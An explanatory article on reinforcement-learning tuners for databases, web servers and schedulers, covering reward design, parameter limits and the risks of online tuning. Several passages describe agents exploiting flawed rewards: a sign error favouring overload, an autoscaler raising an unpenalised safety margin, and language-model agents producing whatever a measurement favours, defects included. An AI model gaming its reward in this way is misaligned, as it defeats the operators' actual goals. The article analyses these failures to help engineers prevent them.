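# Reinforcement learning for tuning software configuration, and the risks of automated configuration changes

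## Configuration parameters and how a learning agent tunes them

Software configuration tuning means choosing values for the parameters that control how a program runs, such as how much memory a database may use, without changing its code. Engineers have mostly done this by hand. Since the late 2000s researchers, and more recently cloud companies, have used reinforcement learning for part of this work. Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a program (the agent) tries actions, receives a numerical score for each result, and learns to choose high-scoring actions more often. In configuration tuning, the agent tries out parameter values on databases, web servers, schedulers and operating systems, often while people are using them.

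Each of these values is a configuration parameter, which engineers also call a knob. A typical example is the size of a database's buffer, the memory where it keeps recently used data so that it accesses the disk less often. A small buffer leads to more disk access, while a large one leaves less memory for everything else on the machine. *Generic Online Optimization of Multiple Configuration Parameters* describes a controller for IBM's DB2 database that adjusts buffer sizes using measured response times.

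Apache, a widely used web server, has a thread limit called MaxClients that caps how many requests it handles at once. If the cap is too low, requests queue while the hardware sits idle, and if it is too high, the requests in progress compete for the hardware. In *Online Response Time Optimization of Apache Web Server*, Liu, Sha and colleagues found that MaxClients has a concave upward effect on response time, so the best value lies between the extremes. That value depends on the machine. In *URL*, Xu, Rao and Bu were surprised to find that the best MaxClients went down when they gave a virtual machine more processors and memory. They guess that a stronger machine finishes each request sooner, so fewer are in progress at any moment.

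Kubernetes, which runs applications across a cluster of machines, has an autoscaler that estimates an application's processor and memory needs from recent use, then adds a configurable safety margin. *SelfTune* (Karthikeyan, Natarajan and colleagues, 2023) lists the default margin as 15% of usage. A larger margin means paying for idle capacity, while a smaller one leaves the application short of resources when traffic jumps.

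### Why defaults and hand tuning fall short

A setting is a choice of value for every parameter being tuned, and the number of possible settings grows quickly with the number of parameters. Ten parameters with five values each make almost ten million settings. Han and Yu (2020), in *Automated Performance Tuning for Highly-Configurable Software Systems*, count more than 600 options in Apache, and Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *PLRTune* that the databases MySQL and PostgreSQL have hundreds each. Only a few parameters matter much for any one workload, but those few differ between workloads.

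An engineer also cannot tune configuration parameters one at a time. In Apache, the number of server processes multiplied by the number of threads in each must stay below MaxClients, so raising one value can force a change in another.

The best settings depend on the kind of traffic a system receives. Xu and colleagues built a three-layer website (Apache in front, the Tomcat application server behind it, and MySQL at the back) and tested it under load from TPC-W, a benchmark that imitates an online bookshop. They tuned eight parameters by hand for each of three kinds of traffic: browsing, shopping and ordering. No single setting suited all three, and the best settings for browsing and shopping did extremely badly on ordering. Similarly, Karthikeyan and colleagues found that the default values of two Kubernetes autoscaler parameters cut throughput to nearly 50% when work arrived in short,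 heavy bursts. One of these parameters sets how long the autoscaler takes to halve the weight of old processor measurements, and its default is 24 hours, which is very long compared with a short burst.

*Auto-tuning Distributed Stream Processing Systems using Reinforcement Learning* (Vaquero and Cuadrado, 2018) cites estimates that many database administrators spend nearly a quarter of their time on tuning, and that developers ignore over 80% of the configuration options available to them.

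Still, tuning doesn't always improve performance much. In pilot results from *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of tuning the engines that serve language models, the best setting found for SGLang had 1.28 times the throughput of the default, while the best for vLLM had only 1.01 times.

### One round of the loop

Karthikeyan and colleagues explain their tuner using a small job scheduler as an example. The scheduler checks the load on the cluster, lets more jobs start if the load is under 80%, and then sleeps before checking again. The parameter is the length of that sleep, which is 5 seconds by default and which the developer allows to vary from 1 to 30 seconds. The scheduler reacts late if it sleeps too long, and reacts to momentary changes in load if it sleeps too briefly.

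With an agent attached, the scheduler reads the load, does its usual work, requests a sleeping time from the agent and sleeps for that long. When it wakes, it measures the load again, computes a reward from it, and sends the reward to the agent with an identifier that links it to the value the agent chose. The agent updates its record of what works, and the next round starts. A round lasts seconds in this example, but an hour or a day in other systems, because some rewards take that long to measure. One common reward is tail latency, the response time that only the slowest few per cent of requests exceed, written p95 for the slowest 5% or p99 for the slowest 1%.

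In reinforcement learning, the state is what the agent knows when it chooses, the action is the change it makes, and the reward is the single number it receives afterward. The policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each state. Han and Yu give an example with four Apache parameters. The state is the current setting, and an action moves one parameter up or down, or switches it on or off. The reward is the relative change in requests served per second.

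| State | KeepAlive | MaxClients | StartServers | ThreadsPerChild | Requests per second | Next action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | off | 102 | 12 | 3 | 10 | turn KeepAlive on | 1 |
| S2 | on | 102 | 12 | 3 | 20 | raise StartServers | 0.25 |
| S3 | on | 102 | 32 | 3 | 25 | raise ThreadsPerChild | 0.2 |
| S4 | on | 256 | 32 | 4 | 30 | lower StartServers | −0.17 |
| S5 | on | 256 | 16 | 4 | 20 | | |

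Turning on KeepAlive, which lets a browser reuse one connection, doubles the throughput from 10 to 20, so the reward is (20 − 10) / 10 = 1. In the third step MaxClients moves too, presumably because 32 processes of 4 threads make 128, more than the old cap of 102. (The last reward looks like a slip: a fall from 30 to 20 works out at −0.33.)

Han and Yu's agent learns by Q-learning, which keeps a table with one cell for each pair of state and action. The cell holds an estimate Q of all the reward that will follow from taking that action there, counting later rounds as well. After each round the agent corrects one cell. In its usual form the rule is

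$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

where r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the system has moved to, and α sets how far one result shifts the estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future reward counts. Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and suppose the best cell in the row for S2 already holds 0.25. The cell for turning KeepAlive on in S1 then goes from 0 to 0.5 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.25), or about 0.61.

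The agent usually takes the action with the highest Q, but with a small probability ε it explores by picking an action at random. Without exploration, it would never find anything better than the first decent setting it met. Han and Yu reduce ε as learning goes on. Xu and colleagues use the random actions to detect when conditions have changed, which gives a live tuner a reason to keep exploring for as long as it runs.

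Other systems define the state and actions differently. Vaquero and Cuadrado, who tuned Spark Streaming, an engine that processes data as it arrives, included 109 parameters and 90 measurements in the state. Yang and colleagues used 74 of MySQL's internal measurements as the state, and each action set all the tuned parameters at once.

### Planning ahead, or not

In the full reinforcement learning problem, each action changes the state from which the next action starts, so Q counts future rewards. An action that makes performance slightly worse now may lead to a much better setting two steps later. The system being tuned can also carry effects forward. If one setting lets a long queue build up, the queue is still there when the next setting takes effect.

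Many tuners that run in production treat the task as a bandit problem, in which the agent picks a setting, sees the reward for that setting only, and doesn't plan ahead. The agent may look at measurements such as current traffic before choosing, but it treats each round as independent. Somashekar, Tandon and colleagues frame their problem this way in *OPPerTune*, and the algorithm in SelfTune likewise works from rewards without any description of the state.

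The main attraction of a bandit is speed. Xu and colleagues considered a plain Q-table for three virtual machines with three parameters each, three values per parameter and six actions per state. They calculated that trying every pair of state and action once would take about 118,000 rounds, or 82 days at the one-minute interval used in their experiments, so they used a neural network to predict the rewards of untried pairs. Karthikeyan and colleagues report that SelfTune needed only about 20 rounds in each of their case studies. They also point out that designing a state description for every new system takes expertise. A bandit skips this step, but it therefore can't represent after-effects. If one setting leaves a queue behind, the resulting delay counts against the next setting.

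Bayesian optimisation, the main rival method, fits a statistical model of performance across all settings and uses it to choose the next one to try. It assumes that the relationship between settings and performance is fixed, so Karthikeyan and colleagues, who are promoting a competing method, consider it poorly suited to a service whose workload keeps changing.

### Offline and online tuning

Offline tuning tries settings on a copy of the system, a simulator or a replayed workload. Bad settings don't affect users, but testing can take a lot of machine time. *CoTune* (2025) cites a case in which measuring a single database setting took up to 166 minutes. Han and Yu's agent needed about 20 hours to converge. To collect training data, Vaquero and Cuadrado ran 80 clusters of ten machines each and changed one parameter at random every 15 minutes until they had roughly 100,000 settings, which takes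 about 13 days at that pace. The results also depend on how closely the test conditions match the live system, so the best setting for last month's replayed traffic may not be the best for today's.

Online tuning tries settings on the system that is serving users. The agent learns from the real workload and can follow it as it changes, which avoids the problem of a test copy that doesn't match production, but the tuning can disrupt service for users. Some parameters take effect only after a restart, and Somashekar and colleagues give the example of a MongoDB parameter that causes close to eight seconds of downtime per change. Exploration does more harm than restarts, since a random setting is often a bad one. Xu and colleagues warned that exploration on production systems can be "prohibitively expensive due to bad client experiences". Several systems combine the offline and online approaches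 by learning a starting policy offline and refining it online.

### From web servers to language models

Bu, Rao and Xu (2009) did the early work on web servers in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Online Web Systems Auto-configuration*. Their agent tuned a three-layer website on virtual machines under TPC-W traffic. It started with an initial policy from a separate step, and they reported that it reached a near-optimal setting in fewer than 25 rounds. In *URL*, a later paper by the same three, the agent adapted to a simultaneous change of traffic and machine size in about five rounds, and a procedure that tuned one parameter at a time ended up about 30% worse. The experiments used laboratory servers with simulated customers, and Bu, Rao and Xu call the scale small.

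Deep reinforcement learning came next. It replaces the table with a neural network, so it can handle far more parameters. Vaquero and Cuadrado applied it to Spark in 2018. CDBTune and QTune, the landmark systems for databases, both appeared in 2019. *Smarter Systems, Less Hassle*, a survey of database tuning, lists QTune as a tuner that takes queries into account. Large-scale deployment began at Microsoft. In 2023 Karthikeyan and colleagues reported on six months of using SelfTune on tens of thousands of machines that run background jobs for Microsoft 365, with throughput up 15–20% in several clusters. In 2024 OPPerTune more than halved p95 latency, though on a benchmark application driven by recorded Microsoft Teams traffic.

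Many tuning systems began using language models in 2025 and 2026. *TuneAgent* (2025) trains one by reinforcement learning to configure the Linux kernel. Others, such as *AgenticDB* (2026) for databases and *TuxBot* (2026) for operating systems, use a model without further training to propose settings based on what it already knows and the results so far. Proposing settings this way takes longer. The database tuner in *Why Database Manuals Are Not Enough* (2026) spends about 26 seconds on each proposal, including 25 seconds waiting for the model, though a database benchmark can take much longer.

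Yang and colleagues give some reason to think reinforcement learning is still useful alongside language-model tuners, which extract hints from manuals. They checked hints of this kind and found that 70% of the hinted parameters in MySQL and 54% in PostgreSQL were either associated with worse performance or never used. In one small experiment on a single MySQL benchmark, they started from the setting a hint-based tuner had settled on and continued with reinforcement learning, which raised the score from about 144 to about 170.

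The tuning loop creates two difficulties, whatever the algorithm. First, the agent's experiments affect users, because the only way to learn what a setting does to a live service is to run the service with it. Second, the agent optimises a measurement, which rarely matches exactly what people wanted. *AutoTuneBench* makes this point about language-model agents, which learn to produce whatever the measurement favours, defects included, because the measurement is their reward. The job scheduler from SelfTune illustrates the problem. Its stated aim is to bring the load as close as possible to 80%, but the reward in the sample code is the current load minus 80%. That reward keeps growing after the load passes the target, so an agent that maximised it as written would prefer a load of 95% to one of 80%. This is only a teaching example and the fix is trivial, but it shows that a single line of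 code can introduce the mistake.

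## Choosing the parameters, their limits and the scope of each agent

Before writing a reward, engineers have to decide which parameters the agent may change, how far it may move them, and which machines it controls. These choices largely determine how long learning takes and how often tuning interrupts the service. They also make some mistakes impossible, regardless of the reward.

### Cutting hundreds of parameters to a few dozen

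A system with n parameters of s values each has sⁿ possible settings, so each added parameter multiplies the total by s. *DOT* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2025) tested every combination of five MySQL parameters with up to five values each, or up to 5⁵ = 3,125 settings. The benchmark runs took about 78 hours, or 90 seconds per setting. At that pace, testing ten parameters with five values each would take 28 years, and testing twenty would take about 270 million years. Practical tuners don't test every setting, but a larger space still slows the search.

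The benchmark application that Somashekar and colleagues used for OPPerTune imitates a social network and has 217 parameters. It consists of many small services, including a web server, a database and several caches. Before tuning starts, OPPerTune's selector shortens the list of parameters. For each parameter, it changes the value while keeping the others at their defaults, runs the application for one round and records the effect on the reward. If a parameter has named options instead of numbers, the selector compares a randomly chosen option with the default. It then ranks the parameters by size of effect, and the operator chooses how many of the top ones to keep. These runs can take place on a test deployment, away from users, and the operator can repeat them when the hardware or workload changes.

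Keeping the top 50 of the 217 parameters worked well. The agent settled within 30 rounds instead of 50, and p95 latency at 2,800 requests per second was 19.2 milliseconds, against 17.9 when it tuned all 217. Keeping only the top 25 raised latency to 23.7 milliseconds.

Changing one parameter at a time takes few test runs, but it can miss a parameter that matters only when another one changes too. A single round also can't separate a small effect from noise. When Wang and colleagues ran the same MySQL setting ten times, the standard deviation of throughput was 4–6% of the mean on two transaction benchmarks. For a more careful ranking, they tested 520 settings of 52 parameters, which took over 14 hours on two machines, although the gain beyond 200 settings was not statistically significant.

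They also measured how many parameters are worth keeping. They used Bayesian optimisation and an expert ranking to tune parameter lists of different lengths on two transaction benchmarks, Sysbench and TPC-C. The table gives averages over five runs, and the tuning times varied a lot between runs.

| Parameters tuned | Sysbench, transactions per second | Sysbench, minutes of tuning | TPC-C, transactions per second | TPC-C, minutes of tuning |
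|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,487 | 312 | 121 | 152 |
| 10 | 1,675 | 272 | 339 | 154 |
| 20 | 1,725 | 218 | 354 | 412 |
| 30 | 1,728 | 268 | 348 | 261 |
| all 52 | 1,720 | 733 | 346 | 560 |

Five parameters were far too few for TPC-C, and tuning more than 20 brought little further gain. On TPC-H, a benchmark of long analytical queries, the number of parameters hardly mattered.

The right list of parameters depends on the workload, but not strongly. The measured top 20 for Sysbench and the top 20 for TPC-C had only about ten parameters in common, but tuning Sysbench with the TPC-C list gave only 3% less throughput than tuning it with its own. The experts' list did as well as Sysbench's own list, while twenty parameters picked at random gave nearly 40% less throughput. An experienced administrator's list therefore seems a good starting point, and it saves half a day of measurements. DOT, the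 tuner that Wang and colleagues built, can start from such a list, then drop parameters that turn out to have little effect and add more when progress stalls.

### What each change costs

Some changes disrupt the service much more than others. Somashekar and colleagues give three examples. Changing the number of worker processes in the web server Nginx requires only a reload, with no downtime. Changing how MongoDB compresses its collections requires a restart, which causes the eight seconds of downtime mentioned earlier. Changing isolcpus, a Linux setting that reserves processors, requires rebooting the whole machine.

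Some tuners ignore these differences. *EMIT* (2024) describes a database tuner that restarts the database for every change, even though some parameters could be changed while the database is running. OPPerTune lets the operator rate how disruptive it is to change each parameter, and uses the ratings to decide how often to change it. For the replayed Teams traffic, it held changes that needed a restart until the daily maintenance window. This avoids extra downtime but slows learning, because a parameter that can change only once a day takes a month to go through 30 rounds.

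Tuning only the parameters that never need a restart led to higher latency in the social-network tests than tuning the full list. At 2,800 requests per second, p95 latency was 24.5 milliseconds against 17.9, and at 3,600 it was 70.5 against 32.7. The selector's top 50 was a compromise, with 20 restarts of individual services per round instead of 29. Rounds in these tests lasted ten minutes, so 20 restarts would still be a lot for a service with real customers.

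OPPerTune's evaluation covers only the restarts that configuration changes cause. A change can also temporarily slow the service or raise the bill for computing resources, but Somashekar and colleagues leave both effects to later work.

### One agent for the whole service, or several

An operator can run one agent for the whole service or a separate one for each region, machine type or machine. Separate agents can adapt to differences in hardware and traffic, but each learns only from its own results, which are 1/36 of the total if 36 agents share the work equally.

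OPPerTune can work out the division itself by learning a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree is a separate agent with its own parameter values. A round goes as follows:

1. The service sends the context, meaning facts such as the cluster, the type of job and the expected number of requests per second.
2. At each junction, the tree multiplies the context values c by a set of weights z, adds up the results and takes one branch if the sum is positive and the other if it isn't.
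3. The leaf at the end of the path supplies the parameter values, and the service runs with them and returns a reward.
4. OPPerTune uses the reward to update both the values in that leaf and the weights at the junctions.

The last step is difficult because a small change to a weight usually has no effect, but occasionally sends the round down a different branch. The learning algorithm needs a gradual response to determine which direction is better. OPPerTune therefore replaces each yes-or-no decision with a smooth one, such as 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right, when it updates the tree.

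All leaves start with the same values, so at first the tree behaves like a single agent. The operator fixes the tree's height. The experiments used a height of 3, which gives 2³ = 8 leaves and therefore at most eight scopes. In an example tree, one path covers jobs of type 1 or 2 in cluster A when traffic exceeds 1,000 requests per second. An engineer can read and question a rule like that, although a junction that combines several facts would be harder to interpret.

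Somashekar and colleagues tested the method on the social-network application by replaying four weeks of Microsoft Teams traffic from three clusters, with each day compressed into 1.2 hours. The agents learned on the first three weeks. The table shows hourly p95 latency in milliseconds for clusters 1, 2 and 3 in the fourth week.

| Method | Agents | Rewards used | Median hour | Worst hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
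| Fixed values chosen by hand | none | none | 12.7 / 12.4 / 12.3 | 23.8 / 1,959 / 4,018 |
| One agent per cluster and two-hour period | 36 | 756 | 10.6 / 9.5 / 10.9 | 19.3 / 21.0 / 36.7 |
| One tree per cluster | up to 24 | 756 | 10.6 / 8.7 / 7.1 | 17.0 / 16.8 / 17.6 |
| One tree for all clusters | 8 | 252 | 10.1 / 8.5 / 7.9 | 23.7 / 17.1 / 33.4 |

The single tree matched or beat the 36 hand-divided agents, or came close, with a third as many rewards. The exception was cluster 1's worst hour, where it did no better than the fixed values. Using a separate tree for each cluster roughly halved the worst-hour figure in cluster 3 but took three times as many rewards.

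The table also shows that the single tree cut p95 latency by 20% to 36% in the median hour. The headline claim that OPPerTune cuts it by more than half holds only in the bad hours of clusters 2 and 3, where the fixed values had failed badly. Avoiding a four-second delay in those hours matters a great deal to users, but it's a different benefit from halving latency in a typical hour.

The other test ran in production, on a Microsoft pipeline that prepares data and trains machine-learning models on Azure. Its two clusters had 120 and 100 machines, and each received about 24 workloads a day. For two weeks, OPPerTune tuned seven parameters of Spark, the data-processing engine. The researchers then compared average completion times over a third week. Dividing the work by hand required 44 agents, one for each combination of 11 job types, two data sizes and two clusters.

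| Method | Cluster 1, minutes | Cluster 2, minutes | Rewards used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 105.9 | 36.7 | none |
| Developers' own rules | 42.4 | 34.5 | none |
| 44 agents divided by hand | 38.6 | 30.8 | 407 |
| Tree with 8 agents | 39.0 | 32.7 | 90 |

The 63% reduction in cluster 1 is relative to starting values that the developers had deliberately kept modest. Compared with the rules the developers had refined over several months, the tree was statistically no better in cluster 1 and about 5% faster in cluster 2. On average, it was slower than those rules for four of the 11 job types. Somashekar and colleagues do not state how they assigned jobs to the four methods, so differences between the jobs may explain part of the result. Still, the tree matched months of expert work using 90 measurements, which is useful, particularly for a team without such experts.

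### Ranges and ordering rules

The simplest limit is a range, such as the 24 to 384 Spark worker processes that a job could use in the Azure pipeline. Giving every job the maximum would not have made the jobs faster, because each would have waited in a queue until that much capacity became free.

The ranges in a product's manual are often too wide to be safe. In *CATUNE*, Lan, Zhang and Dragut (2026) tuned 46 PostgreSQL parameters within the documented ranges, and about 35% of the trials crashed the database. Engineers usually know tighter limits from experience. *Domain-Knowledge Driven Configuration Tuning of Kubernetes Workloads* (Imberti, Cavagnis and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of 65 rules that engineers at the tuning company Akamas collected over years of customer work. One of them flags a memory limit that is too small for a Java program. A solver looks for the cheapest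 values that break as few rules as possible, without trial runs. It cut costs by about 33% on average compared with the values already in use on eight clusters. Akamas sells the tool, and four of the five authors list the company as their affiliation, but the result suggests that written rules can achieve a good part of the savings before an agent learns anything.

Some rules connect two parameters. In PostgreSQL, the number of connections reserved for administrators must be smaller than the total number of connections, or the database won't start. Raising the limit on parallel workers above the limit on worker processes has no further effect. Breaking this second rule does less obvious damage. The database still starts, but the tuner attributes the result to a value that was never in force.

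CATune, the tuner that Lan and colleagues built, uses Bayesian optimisation and enforces ordering rules between parameters, such as the rule that reserved connections must be fewer than total connections. In one test without the rules, 9 of 200 configurations stopped PostgreSQL from starting, and all nine had reserved too many connections. Random choice rarely satisfies such a rule when one parameter's range is much larger than the other's. For example, if the total can be at most 100 but the reserved number can be anything up to 262,143, a random draw obeys the rule less than once in 2,600 tries. CATune picks the total first, say 80, and then picks the reserved number from 0 to 79, so every configuration it generates this way obeys the rules.

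The researchers extracted ten ordering rules from PostgreSQL's documentation and tested them only offline, running 200 trials on the TPC-C benchmark and repeating each experiment four times. The rules raised the best throughput by 33% with the manual's ranges and by 63% with narrower ranges suggested by a language model. The gain was only 5% when they added the rules to GPTuner, which already takes guidance from manuals and searches in two stages, so the benefit depends heavily on the tuner.

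Lan and colleagues also tested the effect of wrong rules by adding two false ordering rules that a language model had invented while reading the documentation. If the best throughput without any rules is 100, CATune reached about 159 with the correct rules and about 68 with the false ones included. Lan and colleagues describe the 32% loss as a drop in the achievable improvement, but their other figures fit only if the final throughput was 32% below that of the tuner with no rules.

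A false rule can do more damage than a missing one, which wastes some trials. If a false rule excludes the best settings, the tuner never tries them, so its trials won't reveal the mistake. CATune keeps an extracted rule only if a passage in the manual supports it and a second call to the language model confirms the match. With ten rules, a person can also read the whole list, which seems well worth the time.

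Correct limits can also be too tight. *GPTuner* (2023) gives the example of a parameter with a suggested value of 90 and a permitted maximum of 86,400. An earlier tuner tried at most four times the suggested value, so it never went above 360. Tuning only five parameters, or only those that don't need a restart, also lowers the performance a tuner can reach. A sensible approach is to exclude only values known to cause harm, then widen any limit that the agent repeatedly reaches.

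### Values with a special meaning

A range also implies that neighbouring values have similar effects, which isn't always true. For some timeouts, 0 means no timeout, so a value of 0 cuts off nothing, while a value of one second cuts off almost everything.

*LlamaTune* (2022) identifies 17 parameters with special values, usually 0 or −1, in PostgreSQL 9.6 and 24 in PostgreSQL 13.6. The special value is the default for about half of the 17. A tuner can easily miss these values. If a parameter has 10,000 possible values, a random draw has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking 0, and a model trained on nearby values gives no reason to try it.

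*LlamaTune* makes the tuner choose the special value more often than it would by chance. *GPTuner* instead splits the parameter into a switch between normal and special behaviour, a normal range, and a special range. The split should also suit OPPerTune's agents, which handle named options separately from numbers and explore numbers in small steps from the current value. Without the split, a small step from 1 to 0 could remove a limit.

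### Checking each setting before applying it

Limits on individual parameters can't catch every bad combination, so the tuner should also check each complete setting before applying it. *AgenticDB*, whose tuner uses a language model to propose settings, does this with ordinary code that follows fixed rules. The code checks that each parameter exists, that its value has the right type and lies within range, and that the machine has enough memory and other resources. It also checks for known conflicts and for any change that would alter the benchmark.

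The check takes less than a hundredth of a second. In one case it rejected a proposal to loosen MySQL's transaction isolation, which governs how visible a transaction's changes are to others running at the same time. The looser level would have changed what the benchmark was testing, and trying it would have wasted about 90 seconds. In another case it stopped a change to a Linux parameter that didn't exist on that system.

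It missed a conflict in PostgreSQL, however. The language model proposed the minimal level of write-ahead logging (the log from which the database recovers after a crash) but left on the processes that send this log to other servers. PostgreSQL failed to restart, and a separate recovery program had to restore the old logging level. The introduction to *AgenticDB* describes this conflict as documented, so one extra rule would have caught it. An ordering rule wouldn't have helped, because the conflict depends on a named option, not on which of two numbers is larger.

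### Parameters to withhold

Some parameters should not be available to the agent at all, especially those where a bad change improves the reward or leaves it unchanged but causes harm later or elsewhere.

The case for limiting what an agent can change is clearest for parameters that protect data. MySQL's innodb_flush_log_at_trx_commit controls whether the database forces its log to disk each time a transaction commits. Relaxing it makes writes faster, but the harm appears only after a crash, when recent transactions may be missing. *AgenticDB* treats such parameters inconsistently, since its checks reject looser transaction isolation but it lists this logging parameter as one to adjust when writes are slow.

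Security parameters, such as those for encryption, passwords and access rights, should also be excluded from tuning, mainly because some of them affect performance. Encryption uses processor time, so an agent rewarded for speed could gain by turning it off. Both Wang and colleagues and Lan and colleagues exclude security parameters, along with file locations, but on the grounds that they don't affect performance.

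The agent should also have no control over how the service meters usage or charges customers, since a billing error would not show up in latency or throughput. For parameters that only change the operator's own costs, such as the number of machines, a spending cap makes more sense than a ban, because much of the benefit of tuning comes from adjusting them. Logging and monitoring parameters should also be protected, because people need those records to check what the agent has done.

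The safest way to stop an agent from changing a parameter is to leave that parameter out of the agent's possible actions and have separate code reject any attempt to change it. Penalising the agent for a forbidden change is weaker, because the penalty comes only after the change. Penalties also worked less well for ordinary ordering rules in Lan and colleagues' comparison on TPC-C, where removing invalid settings in advance raised throughput by 54% and penalising them raised it by 38%.

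## Turning the service's goal into a reward

People usually describe what they want from a service in words, such as fast pages at a reasonable cost, but a learning agent needs a single number after each round. To produce that number, engineers must decide what to measure, for how long, whether to use the average or the slowest cases, what to compare the result with, and how to combine conflicting goals. Microsoft researchers describe this work as highly challenging and heavily dependent on expert knowledge in *Reward Copilot for RL-driven Systems Optimization* (2025).

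### What to measure

SelfTune's main deployment at Microsoft tuned a scheduler called Workload Manager (WLM). The machines it runs on handle user requests, such as reading email, which have to finish within a few milliseconds. They also run background tasks, such as indexing, which make up more than 70% of all tasks. WLM's goal is to run as many background tasks as possible without slowing down user requests.

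Developers give WLM a lower and an upper limit for each machine's use of processor, memory, disk and network. At regular intervals, WLM compares actual use with these limits. If all four resources are below their lower limits, WLM lets one more background task run at the same time. If any is above its upper limit, WLM halves the number of tasks. An upper processor limit of 60%, for example, reserves 40% for users.

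SelfTune tunes RefreshCycle, the interval between these checks, separately on each machine. The default was 20 minutes in one cluster and 6 seconds in two others. With a check every 20 minutes, going from one task to ten takes three hours. With a check every 6 seconds, a spike of about 20 seconds can cut the number of tasks from ten to one.

Karthikeyan and colleagues used two rewards for WLM, each calculated over a day. Healthy utilisation is the share of time that a resource is neither over-used nor under-used. The grant ratio is the share of submitted background tasks that WLM runs. Both have a maximum of 1. They chose the grant ratio for two clusters where WLM was rejecting many tasks, and healthy utilisation for a third where the processors were mostly over-used.

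Both rewards are proxies, measured quantities that stand in for the goal people care about. Healthy utilisation treats an idle processor and an overloaded one as equally bad, and it falls on a quiet day whatever the agent does. The grant ratio avoids that problem, but it counts a tiny task and a large one equally. Neither reward includes the response times of users' own work, so users depend on WLM's upper limits to protect them.

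The teams that submit background tasks care about throughput, the number of tasks completed in a day. Karthikeyan and colleagues used throughput as a held-out outcome, meaning they left it out of the reward and used it to check whether the agent had helped. Throughput rose while SelfTune was running. If they had rewarded the agent for throughput, they would have needed another measure for the check.

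Totals are risky as rewards because they change with the amount of traffic. *An Inquiry into Machine Learning-based Automatic Configuration Tuning Services* (Van Aken, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a field study at the bank Société Générale that tuned an Oracle database to reduce DB Time, the total time the database spends processing user requests. The bank's administrators like this measure because it expresses delays from every part of the database in the same unit. The total worked as a reward because each test replayed the same recorded queries. On live traffic, it would rise in every busy hour, so the agent would need the time per request instead.

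### Getting the sign right

In SelfTune's job-scheduler example, the sample code calculates the reward from the current load L and the target of 0.80 as

$$r = L - 0.80$$

As explained earlier, this formula favours overload. Taking the negative of the absolute difference fixes it:

$$r = -\,|L - 0.80|$$

| Load | Reward in the sample code | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
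| 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | +0.15 | −0.15 |

The two formulas give the same reward at every load up to 0.80, so a developer who tested the sample code on a lightly loaded cluster would see nothing wrong.

Other parts of the code limit the damage. The scheduler starts fewer new jobs as the load approaches the 0.80 target and none once it gets there. Its sleep time between checks must also stay within fixed limits. The load can still exceed the target if running jobs need more capacity than expected, and the agent would favour sleep times that make this more likely. The two rewards in the real WLM deployment don't have this problem, because a higher value is always better for each.

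The corrected formula penalizes loads of 0.65 and 0.95 equally. If overload is worse, the developer can multiply the penalty above the target by, say, 3, so that a load of 0.95 scores −0.45.

A metric that should stay low, such as latency, also needs a minus sign when it is used as a reward. The slides for Karthikeyan and colleagues' conference talk show code that passes p95 latency and wasted memory to SelfTune as rewards without the minus sign. Their experiments reduced latency, so the real code presumably reversed the sign somewhere, but anyone who copied the slides could train an agent to slow the service down. A quick test is to run the reward function on one good and one bad measurement and check that the good one scores higher.

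### How long to measure

A short measurement window gives the agent more rounds to learn from. Yang and colleagues ran most of their database benchmarks for 60 seconds per setting, while an agent on WLM gets one reward a day. However, a daily reward covers both busy and quiet hours, so the evening drop in traffic doesn't look like an effect of the agent's change.

Longer windows also average out brief disturbances, but they can't remove slow ones. Van Aken and colleagues ran the same ten-minute workload with the same setting once a week for six months. Results on a single virtual machine varied by up to a factor of four, probably because of delays in the disk storage it shared with other users. An hour-long test wouldn't have helped much if the storage was slow for the whole week.

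The period over which the reward is measured should be long enough to include the harm a setting can do. Karthikeyan and colleagues tuned the Kubernetes autoscaler with a reward based on throughput during 15 minutes of peak traffic. Reserving more capacity helps during the peak but wastes money afterwards, when the agent is no longer measuring. They therefore added a penalty on the parameter that sets how long the autoscaler takes to halve the weight of old processor measurements, because a shorter time lets it release capacity sooner after a peak.

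The agent cut that time from 24 hours to about 45 seconds, as intended. It also raised the autoscaler's safety margin from 15% of usage to 150%, a change the penalty didn't cover. Karthikeyan and colleagues report that the autoscaler freed capacity right after the peak, but they give results for throughput, not for waste in quiet hours. Measuring idle capacity over a whole day would have been a more direct way to discourage waste.

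Replayed workloads need a time limit too, because a bad setting can make a ten-minute recording take hours to run. Van Aken and colleagues stopped each replay after 45 minutes.

### Average or tail

Suppose 1,000 requests each take 50 milliseconds with one setting. With another setting, 940 take 20 milliseconds and 60 take 400. The second setting has the lower average, about 43 milliseconds, but its p95 latency is 400 milliseconds. An agent rewarded for a low average would choose it, and 6% of requests would take eight times as long as with the first setting.

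Tail latency measures can also miss slow requests. If 40 of the 1,000 requests took ten seconds each, p95 would not show it, because those requests are all in the slowest 5%. Using p99 would reveal the problem but requires more data. In a window with 1,000 requests, p99 depends on about ten of them, so a single brief fault can change the reward.

### What to compare the result with

An agent can receive the raw measurement as its reward, or a comparison with some baseline. *Towards a General Framework for ML-based Self-tuning Databases* (2020) defines the reward as the improvement over performance with default values. Dividing by a fixed starting value puts large and small databases on the same scale without changing which setting is best. The shared scale helps when one agent learns from many databases.

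CDBTune, the 2019 database tuner, compares each result with both the starting performance and the previous step. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *CDBTune+*, an extended account of the system, explain that they wanted to imitate an experienced administrator, who checks whether the database is better than at the start and whether the latest change helped. For throughput T at step t, the two comparisons are

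$$\Delta_0 = \frac{T_t - T_0}{T_0}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{prev}} = \frac{T_t - T_{t-1}}{T_{t-1}}$$

and the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} \left((1+\Delta_0)^2 - 1\right)\,|1+\Delta_{\text{prev}}| & \text{if } \Delta_0 > 0 \\ -\left((1-\Delta_0)^2 - 1\right)\,|1-\Delta_{\text{prev}}| & \text{if } \Delta_0 \le 0 \end{cases}$$

If the reward r is positive but performance fell since the previous step, CDBTune sets r to 0. For latency, it reverses the sign of both comparisons, so a decrease counts as an improvement.

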